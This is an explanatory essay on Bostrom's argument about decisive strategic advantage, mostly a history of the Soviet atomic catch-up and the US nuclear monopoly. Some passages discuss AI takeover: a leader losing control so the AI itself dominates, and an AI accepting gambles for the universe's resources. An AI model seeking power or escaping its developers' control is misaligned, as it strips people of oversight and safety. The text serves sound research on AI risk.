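# Cold War Technology Gaps and the Question of Whether One AI Project Could Win Outright

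## What the comparison is meant to show

From the 1940s to the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop a series of technologies, including the atomic bomb, the satellite and the long-range missile. The second country followed the first by about a month in the closest race and by five years in the widest. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used these delays to consider a question with no direct precedent, which is whether a leading AI project would stay far enough ahead, for long enough, to impose its will on everyone else.

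The best-known version of the comparison is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom asked whether, after a machine matched human beings in general reasoning, its further improvement would leave the world with one dominant power or many. The answer depends partly on how far apart the leading projects are when that improvement begins. To gauge that distance, he looked at past races and concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies.

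He turned to history because he had little other evidence. The AI systems available to him as examples in 2014 included IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted simple facts from web pages. He judged the best of them far below an ordinary adult on any reasonable measure of general ability, and noted that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising projects. No two teams were nearing human-level AI, so nobody could measure the gap between them. Large software projects might have been a better comparison than bombs. But bombs and rockets have clear dates, and he found the lags between software projects hard to date because developers release software in stages and rival products seldom do quite the same things. Direct measurements of the lag between rival AI models cover only the years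 since 2023.

### The terms

A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are, in Bostrom's words, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state would have one if its AI-designed weapons could find and destroy every other country's nuclear forces before anyone fired. A company would not have one just because it had the most popular AI assistant on the market. The term refers to the ability to dominate, whether or not the holder would use it.

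Real examples of outright victory through better technology are hard to find. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had also brought diseases to which they were immune, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Even for conquests smaller than world scale, it is hard to say how much of the victory came from better technology.

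The lag is the time between the leader reaching a milestone and a follower reaching it, which is also the leader's lead over that follower. The Soviet Union put a person into space in April 1961, the United States about a month later, and China in 2003. The Soviet lead was therefore about a month over the nearest follower, meaning the second project to reach the milestone, and 42 years over the third country. The shorter lead is the relevant one for a question about world domination, because a single rival of similar strength may be enough to prevent it.

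Diffusion is the spread of a technology from leader to followers by any channel, including publication, spying, imitation, purchase and independent discovery. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found both independently and had announced them by 1978. The word can also mean the spread of a technology through an economy, which can take decades even if the technology reaches a rival's laboratory in a month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses this second meaning when it separates disputes about how fast AI will transform society from disputes about how fast its capabilities will grow.

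One way AI technology spreads is that developers choose to release it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023. Followers then have the finished model at once, though not necessarily the skill to build the next one. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and may sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or may use the model only in-house and not disclose how good it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models this last possibility, with rival AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. In this model, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

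Takeoff is the passage of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom measures it from the point when a machine matches an ordinary adult with the usual reference works and technical aids to "strong superintelligence", an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. In his chapter on speed, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and a slow one decades or centuries. In the next chapter, which discusses the historical lags, a fast takeoff may last weeks and a slow one "many years or decades". The comparison with past races uses the second set of durations. By those figures, a system that went from matching a human being to outclassing humanity within a month would have had a fast takeoff. If it took a year, the takeoff would be medium. A slow takeoff would look more like the Industrial Revolution, with time to train experts and negotiate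 treaties.

Somewhere in the takeoff there may be a crossover point, after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, from the project's staff and from the outside world. The crossover arrives when the system's own share exceeds the other two together: if the staff and the outside world contribute 100 units of useful design work a month and the system contributes 101, it has crossed. From then on every gain in intelligence adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain. In one illustrative model Bostrom has capability doubling every 18 months before the system makes any real contribution of its own. The first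 doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18. These figures depend on his supposing that the system becomes easier to improve in exact proportion as it becomes more capable, which he offers as an illustration and does not claim to know. If the difficulty stays constant instead, and the system does all the work, growth is exponential, at a rate that depends on how great the difficulty is.

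### From the lag to a winner

With these terms in place, the inference from the Cold War to AI has four steps.

1. In past technology races, the nearest follower trailed the leader by a certain length of time.
2. A race to advanced AI will show gaps of about the same length.
3. Comparing that gap with the duration of a takeoff tells us whether the leader will finish its takeoff before the follower has got far with its own.
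4. A project that finishes its takeoff before the rest can turn its head start into power over them.

Any one of these four steps can be false while the other three are true. If one is false, a project might still win some other way, but the historical gaps would give no reason to expect it.

In the first step, the length of each lag depends on which two events count as the same achievement, and Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the gaps are "often somewhat arbitrary" for this reason. The step also assumes that the chosen races are a fair sample. He chose technologies that both superpowers cared about a great deal, and a technology that nobody bothers to copy has no lag to record. Still, if the historical figures turned out to be worthless, the rest of the argument could use lags measured between AI developers instead.

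Applying the Cold War figures to AI assumes that similar factors determine how quickly followers catch up in both cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the common objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, non-state actors do much of the research, and its development is fast and uncertain. Hatz still defends the analogy, on the grounds that writers use it to borrow concepts, learn from failed policies and get ambitious proposals a hearing, and that these uses do not require the two technologies to be much alike. That seems right, but applying a number of months from one technology to the other does require them to be alike, at least in how followers catch up.

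It is unclear whether the differences between AI and Cold War technologies would make a lead easier or harder to keep. A finished AI is software, and Bostrom observes that a thief could carry it off on a portable memory device, which nobody could do with a uranium enrichment plant. But he also thinks that an AI doing its own research might leak less than a human laboratory, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. Toby Ord, whose 2022 study of the Manhattan Project Hatz summarises, argued that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the key ideas would get out and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety research.

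If AI lags do resemble the historical ones, they are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. A leader four months ahead of its nearest follower would finish a week-long takeoff before the follower started, but in a thirty-year takeoff four months would hardly matter, and several projects would go through it side by side. Bostrom thinks a medium takeoff could go either way. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year, with the crossover after nine months, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader can break away even though the two takeoffs overlap, because it reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve and the follower reaches its crossover only in month fifteen. The lag stays at six months, but the difference in ability grows as the leader goes through the steep part of the curve first.

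The argument works only if the follower cannot copy the leader's advances along the way. It also needs an estimate of how long a takeoff lasts, which the Cold War cases cannot provide. Bostrom grants that nothing comparable to a fast or medium takeoff has happened before, and his reasons for expecting one are theoretical. If he is wrong and the takeoff is slow, a head start the size of the historical lags would not be decisive, even if those lags are accurate and the AI lags match them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to reach a similar conclusion without an explosive takeoff, also by analogy with historical cases. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he defined a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and admitted that one of his key arguments had an important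 flaw.

Even if the leader does finish first, the fourth step assumes that superintelligence is enough for domination and that nobody can stop the leader in time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, and that a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. So anyone who expects AI to yield a decisive strategic advantage has to explain what makes AI unusual. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred-billion-dollar budget would need a 100-fold jump, so the objection is weaker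 against a giant firm or a government than against the small group he had in mind. Grace added that an AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, if its many copies worked for many different owners.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be enough to do this. On a numbered scale of AI capability, a project at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that sees itself falling behind can also steal the leader's model, or sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies, at 2025 levels of security, could not prevent a determined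 state from stealing a model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the other side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and how intelligent a system would have to be to provide one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes analysts as still divided. Some fear that AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect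 espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

A lead of a few months is most likely to outlast the takeoff if the takeoff is fast, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would also raise the risk of the leader losing control of its own system. The AI, rather than the people who built it, might then have a decisive strategic advantage.

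## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949, and how the Soviet Union caught up

The United States tried hard to keep the atomic bomb to itself, and for about four years no rival had one. It set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, near Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months and 13 days later. The lag is usually given as 49 months.

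This compares first tests, and a country that has tested a bomb may not yet have a usable weapon. For the United States, the delay between the two was short. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a bomb could have been ready to drop on Japan by 31 July, fifteen days after the test, and that only the weather delayed it after that.

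To build a bomb, a country needs a material whose atoms will split in a runaway chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes two ways to get it. One is to separate uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, from the rest. The two forms are chemically identical, so the work is extremely laborious, and it took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The other way is to put natural uranium into a nuclear reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. This is cheaper, but the bomb is harder to design. It works by implosion, in which explosive charges all round a ball of plutonium crush it inwards at the same instant.

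The Trinity device and the first Soviet bomb both used plutonium. To build its bomb, the Soviet Union needed uranium ore, factories to turn the ore into pure metal, a reactor, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and a design that worked. Spies could supply the design, but not the several hundred tonnes of uranium.

### What Americans expected

One of the earliest and best forecasts came in September 1944, when Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson about what would happen after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. The National Security Archive reports that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg believe Bush and Conant wrote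 because President Roosevelt was too confident of keeping a British and American monopoly. Three or four years from the memorandum would be 1947 or 1948, at most two years before the first Soviet test in 1949. If the count starts at Trinity, the range is 1948 to 1949, which includes the year of the test.

Stimson took a similar view but didn't put a number on it. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), his notes for a meeting with President Truman on 25 April, he wrote that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay alone in it. He explained that scientists in many countries knew parts of the process, though few knew all of it. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which he had set up to advise on the bomb, met a group of industrialists and came away convinced that the United States was three to ten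 years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Groves expected the lead to last much longer, arguing in the spring of 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. After the war, Time's *World War III Preview* reported that the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union, thought it might have a bomb in three years and scoffed at Groves for telling senators that it would take 20 to 60.

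His Senate testimony of November 1945 gives some idea of how he reached such figures. A senator asked how long he would need to build a bomb again if he had his current knowledge but no plants. He answered that it would probably take two years if nobody interfered, compared with almost three the first time. If he built only one production process instead of several in parallel, it would take three years, perhaps four. He thought that other countries could match American basic science in about two years if they made a serious effort. He told the senators that preparing the material "was the hard job", particularly learning to run the separation plants, and that the "real secret" did not lie in the design work at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

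By Groves's own account, a country with American resources would need two to four years to build a bomb. He forecast that the Soviet Union would need at least sixteen years longer, so he must have had a low opinion of Soviet resources.

Part of that opinion concerned uranium. Groves chaired the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and Britain had been buying up the world's ore since 1944. In December 1945 he wrote to Robert Patterson, who chaired the Combined Policy Committee, that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. He called Russian raw materials "far inferior" and said the Soviets could probably not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also reported that the Trust's nations held only 35 per cent of the large, poor deposits that countries might develop over ten years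 or more if they ignored the cost, and that the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. The exception for cost proved important, because the Soviet Union was already mining poor ore by 1946.

Groves also doubted the workforce that a dictatorship could bring to the job. When a senator asked him to imagine running the plants with slave labour, he replied that forced workers were good for shovelling dirt but useless in a complicated technical process, where one man could turn a valve and turn it back without anyone noticing. Neither man named the Soviet Union in this exchange, but someone who believed this could easily expect a police state to struggle.

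The CIA's forecasts lay between these extremes and became less accurate over time. Steury (2005) traces them in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953. In July 1948 its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury finds the same dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, finds the mid-1953 date in a still later paper, which analysts produced about three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

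The Soviet test came almost four years before the CIA's most probable date and about ten months before its earliest one. British intelligence expected a bomb by January 1951 and was wrong by less than a year and a half. In a dissertation, Houghton describes 1953 as the consensus among American scientists, soldiers, politicians and intelligence officers. That seems too broad, given what Bush, Conant and Langmuir had said.

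The CIA's method was better than its results. In June 1947 its analysts assumed that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up in Moscow in December 1946, and the first bomb test followed 32 months later. The analysts therefore put the starting point about five months late but got the time from reactor to bomb almost exactly right. American experience was a very good guide to that interval, although Steury argues that it was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable because it left out the help that the Soviets had from spies, published information and German scientists.

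The forecasts slipped to 1953 mainly because the analysts thought the Soviets were short of uranium and of equipment to process it, despite evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a former I. G. Farben works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun to make 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. Very pure calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The CIA calculated that this was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and its analysts recognised that this quantity suggested two large plutonium reactors. But they trusted their estimate of Soviet ore, which was too low to supply a project of that size because it relied on pre-war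 geological surveys that had missed deposits in the Urals.

Groves and the CIA had therefore identified the right obstacle. They were wrong about how long it would hold the Soviets up.

### How the knowledge reached the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had physicists who could make use of what they learned. One of them, Lev Landau, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the country had an official nuclear programme from 1939. Soviet physicists also saw that a uranium bomb must use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat would blow the uranium apart before much of it had split. The American programme missed this for two years, until the British pointed it out. Ord, citing the historian David Holloway, says the Soviet programme was the only other one that definitely recognised the need for fast neutrons.

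The German invasion of 1941 made the bomb a much lower priority for the Soviet Union. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Manhattan Project, by Groves's count, directly employed 120,000 people at its peak.

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister with access to secret war files, sent Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists had worked out how much uranium a bomb would need and what a plant would cost. American officials were slow to act on their own copy, and Soviet scientists may have seen the British results slightly before most American scientists did. In March 1943 another source told the Soviets that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which they could use in a bomb. Ord thinks the source was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British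 programme.

Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. That October, Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb and of ways to purify plutonium. Ord's separate list says the Soviets learned of the idea of implosion only in March 1945, from an unknown source, so one of these dates may be wrong. In September 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, handed over details of the explosive charges and of the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. In October Fuchs supplied a very detailed account of the whole implosion bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000.

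By the autumn of 1945, the Soviet Union had most of the information that could be written down about the bomb the Americans had tested in July. Soviet designers may have followed that information closely. According to a post by Lynceans, the first Soviet device had a yield of about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

Much of this theft happened while the two countries were allies. The United States was sending the Soviets large amounts of industrial goods and information under the Lend-Lease programme. The Soviets called their stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease shipments. They also asked openly for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans agreed, but made sure the uranium they sent was impure.

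On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government made some of its work on the bomb public in the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Leslie Groves, the project's director, had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to go home after the war and talk. The report would set limits on what they could discuss, and he could then have anyone who went further prosecuted. It covered the separation of uranium, reactors and the making of plutonium, but left out implosion.

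The Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the bomb project, would have greatly helped a country starting from nothing. Ord thinks the Soviets gained little from it beyond confirmation, because their spies had already told them most of what it contained, though not always reliably. One exception was a sentence in the first printing about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the chain reaction absorb neutrons and can shut the reactor down. Groves's censors had meant to keep this out and removed it from the second printing. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion, and realised that the problem mattered.

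The most valuable information may have been that the bomb worked, which no censor could hide. Until 1945 no government knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares the decision to pursue one to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, because a country could spend a fortune and get nothing. After Hiroshima that risk was gone, and the Soviets expanded their programme at once. In a June 1945 report that the National Security Archive reproduces, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under the physicist James Franck had warned that a nuclear arms race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

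The Soviet Union also took what it could from defeated Germany. Its most useful find was uranium. Kurchatov estimated that the German stock brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites. Among the German specialists who went to the Soviet Union was Nikolaus Riehl, from the company that had made uranium metal for the Third Reich. He left in 1945 with six co-workers. Western intelligence learned where he was from Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had taken to a job interview with Riehl and then allowed to go home. Krebs promptly crossed to the Western side of Berlin. He reported that Riehl's team was processing uranium on an industrial scale, in electric furnaces, at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow. Some of the Bitterfeld calcium also went to Elektrostal.

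Other Germans, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, worked on separating uranium isotopes at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Their work was meant to produce uranium-235, so it can have contributed little to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. Riehl's uranium metal was more relevant to that bomb.

### Why it still took four years

The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, enough for several bombs. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. With no waste, producing 500 tonnes of uranium would take at most about 1,000 tonnes of the richer ore, but 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes of the poorer ore. From April 1946 Western governments also restricted the export of equipment that might help with this work.

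The uranium then had to go through a reactor. The Soviets started a small reactor in Moscow in December 1946, but it took them another eighteen months, until June 1948, to start one in the Urals large enough to make plutonium for bombs. They tested their first bomb fourteen months later, after the reactor had produced enough plutonium and chemists had extracted it.

Documents were of limited help to the Soviets. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, listed what the American monopoly consisted of: stockpiles, plants, raw materials, theoretical knowledge, a large body of skilled people, and know-how "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". Spies could get the theoretical knowledge, but the Soviets had to build or learn most of the rest themselves. Groves had said that the Americans, too, took "a long,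 long time" to learn to operate their plants, and that they were often on the brink of failure.

The Soviet Union had the plans in hand but took four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb, while the Americans had taken less than three without any plans. The Soviet Union was poorer and had just fought the war on its own territory, and both must have slowed the work. But the comparison suggests that a lack of plans was not its main obstacle.

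The Soviets' late start also contributed to the gap. The Americans began in earnest about three years before the Trinity test, and the Soviets only after Hiroshima, so roughly three of the four years of lag come from the difference in starting dates and the remaining year or so from slower work. If Stalin had funded the bomb heavily in 1943, the gap would probably have been smaller, but it is hard to say by how much, since he would have had neither the German uranium nor proof that a bomb could be built. When a follower waits for the leader to succeed before making a serious effort, the lag is the time the follower needs to do the work. The Soviets spent most of that time getting uranium and turning it into plutonium.

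The usual estimate, according to Ord, is that the Soviet Union would have needed another one to two years to build the bomb without its spies, though he warns that nobody can know for sure. Rhodes favours two years, mainly because of plutonium. The Soviets learned in March 1943 that a reactor could make bomb material. Without spies, they would have learned it 29 months later, when the Smyth Report came out in August 1945. But they could not have made full use of those months, because for most of them the programme was tiny and had very little uranium, so two years looks more like the top of the range than the middle.

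A more general problem with such estimates is that saving time on one part of a project does not finish it sooner if another part takes longer. If the plutonium won't be ready until 1949, a bomb design finished in 1946 is no better than one finished in 1948. Fuchs's detailed account of the implosion bomb may therefore have saved less time than its quality would suggest. The tip about plutonium was more useful because it told the Soviets which plants to build. The captured German uranium, which brought the reactor forward by about a year, may have hastened the first test as much as the spies did.

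If the usual estimate is right, without espionage the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb between the summer of 1950 and the summer of 1951, and the lag would have been five to six years. The British forecast a test in January 1951, which is in the middle of this range. This may be a coincidence, but the British, like the CIA, believed that the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets gained from spying.

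Ord bases his warning that secrecy would not keep AI rivals far behind on the speed of these leaks, which he estimates came roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. But the Soviets had a detailed account of the implosion bomb in October 1945 and needed almost four more years to make one. Leaked ideas would let an AI rival catch up much faster than that if it already had everything else it needed. But it could know exactly what the leader had done and still be years behind if it first had to obtain something as scarce as uranium was for the Soviets. Advanced computing chips are the obvious candidate.

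## What the United States could do with its nuclear monopoly

During its four-year monopoly, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, but it didn't attack anyone else with nuclear weapons or stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The monopoly is the closest historical test of whether a project that gets far enough ahead can turn its lead into power over everyone else. Some people think the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and left it unused, while others think it never had one because four years was too short to build enough bombs.

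### A small stockpile

The United States had 2 nuclear weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but the official figures are probably more reliable because they come from the government that built the weapons.

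The force was even less ready than the official figures suggest. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none of the weapons in the stockpile up to July 1948 was assembled, and that 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Through 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 B-29 bombers modified to carry atomic weapons, all in one group in New Mexico. In 1947 Truman learned how few bombs he had. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) quotes someone in the room who recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The armed forces thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the stockpile did not pass that number until 1951, two years after the first Soviet test.

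The shortage was partly technical. After the war Groves struggled to hold on to the parts of the Manhattan Project that made bomb material, and for a time faults seemed likely to force at least a partial shutdown of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium. But the government was in no great hurry either. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than halfway through the monopoly, and says that tight budgets then held it back. The Korean War, which began in 1950, led to larger budgets. When a commission proposed a larger air force in 1948, *Time* reported that even this force would be too small to win a war outright, because one large enough would cost too much in peacetime.

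### What an attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how an atomic attack would affect the Soviet war effort. The Chiefs gave the job to six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon. In May 1949 Harmon, Rice and colleagues delivered *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, now usually called the Harmon Report.

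The officers assessed the war plan then in force, TROJAN. It called for bombers to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs (133, by Rosenberg's account), and then to continue with both atomic and conventional weapons. The officers looked only at the first phase and assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They were instructed to leave the bombers' chances of getting through for a separate study.

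On that generous assumption, Harmon and colleagues expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The oil industry would suffer most, with at least a 70 per cent chance of losing three-quarters of its refining capacity, including all the plants that made high-octane aviation fuel. Electricity generation would hardly suffer, and unskilled labour could quickly repair most of the damage to railway lines.

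The officers concluded that this "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". They gave several reasons:

- The industrial losses would not be permanent. Germany had kept up its war production under heavy bombing until 1944, when the weight of the attacks and the advance of Allied armies became too much for it, and the officers expected the Soviets to repair and improvise in the same way.
- For most Soviet citizens, the bombing would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers, and it would make them more willing to fight.
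- The Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later, as its fuel and equipment ran out.

The estimated deaths were roughly a tenth of those the Soviet Union had suffered in the Second World War without surrendering. If only half the bombs had arrived, both the deaths and the area destroyed would have fallen by roughly half, according to the officers' table.

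The planners had reserved some bombs for the Soviet atomic programme, but Harmon and colleagues reported that nobody knew enough about its plants to justify aiming a single bomb at them. There was also no evidence that the attacks on the cities would destroy much of the programme by accident. This is one of their less famous findings, but it may be the most important for the question of domination. It means that in May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, the United States could have killed millions of people and still not have kept its monopoly.

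The officers called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and they thought the advantages of using it early in a war would be "transcending". The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report, though they doubted that anyone could predict the psychological effects with much confidence. Both groups expected the bomb to help win a long war that armies would also have to fight.

### Giving it up, threatening war, or neither

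The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's delegate, presented the United Nations with a plan that drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An international authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and all the plants that could turn them into bomb material. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals, the authority would have spread these plants among many countries, so that no country could gain atomic supremacy by suddenly seizing the ones on its own soil. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

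The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Bostrom's explanation is that Stalin could see that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans kept their bombs until the new system was running. The Soviets proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs, when only the United States had any. Stalin was also three years from a bomb of his own, which he had good reason to expect and would have had to give up under Baruch's terms.

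The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the refusal justified an ultimatum. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell 1948), he wrote that he had urged the countries in favour of international control to form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it allowed inspection. He expected America to win such a war, but only after the Red Army had overrun Western Europe and destroyed it beyond recovery. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he added.

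Scholars still disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes the claim that the West should attack from the claim that it should attack unless the Soviets, under threat of war, agree to international controls. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, holds that Russell made only the conditional claim and that his aim was to prevent a war. Blitz describes the policy fairly, but in the same letter Russell said he did not think the Russians would yield without war, so by May 1948 he was recommending a threat he expected to have to carry out. Albert Einstein also thought the world needed an international government, but he wanted to invite the Soviets to join one and to go ahead without them if they declined.

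Military strategists had advised Russell to wait. They said that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet keep the Red Army from reaching the Straits of Dover, and that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no bomb. Russia tested its first bomb less than sixteen months after Russell wrote the letter.

American officers also discussed preventive war. The historian Gian Gentile describes the idea as widespread among them after 1945, although they were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first. The bluntest remarks date from 1950, after the monopoly had ended. History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006) reports that Major General Orville Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter that year that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force suspended him. *Life*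 magazine's 1957 obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark was reported secondhand after his death and is weak evidence of what he would have advised in 1946.

Truman's government kept its bombs, built more of them and tried to contain the Soviet Union without issuing an ultimatum. The monopoly gave it surprisingly little leverage. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, which he might not have dared to do if he had thought the Americans could defeat him at will. They responded by flying in supplies. Fear of the bomb may have been part of the reason he did not shoot the planes down, but deterring an attack on an airlift takes far less power than controlling the world.

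### Why a government might hold back, and an AI might not

Bostrom thinks the United States might have turned its monopoly into lasting dominance. It could have built as many bombs as possible and then threatened or carried out a first strike against the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme. Or it could have bargained for a United Nations that had no vetoes and was the only holder of nuclear weapons. He then asks why a human government in such a position might do nothing, and whether the same reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI.

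States are cautious partly because extra resources matter less to those who already have a lot. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much, even though the average outcome is the same. An AI might lack this reason for caution, because it might value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. One member of Katja Grace's online reading group applied this to 1945, arguing that the United States would probably have turned down a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or its own destruction, while an AI seeking the resources of the whole reachable universe might accept.

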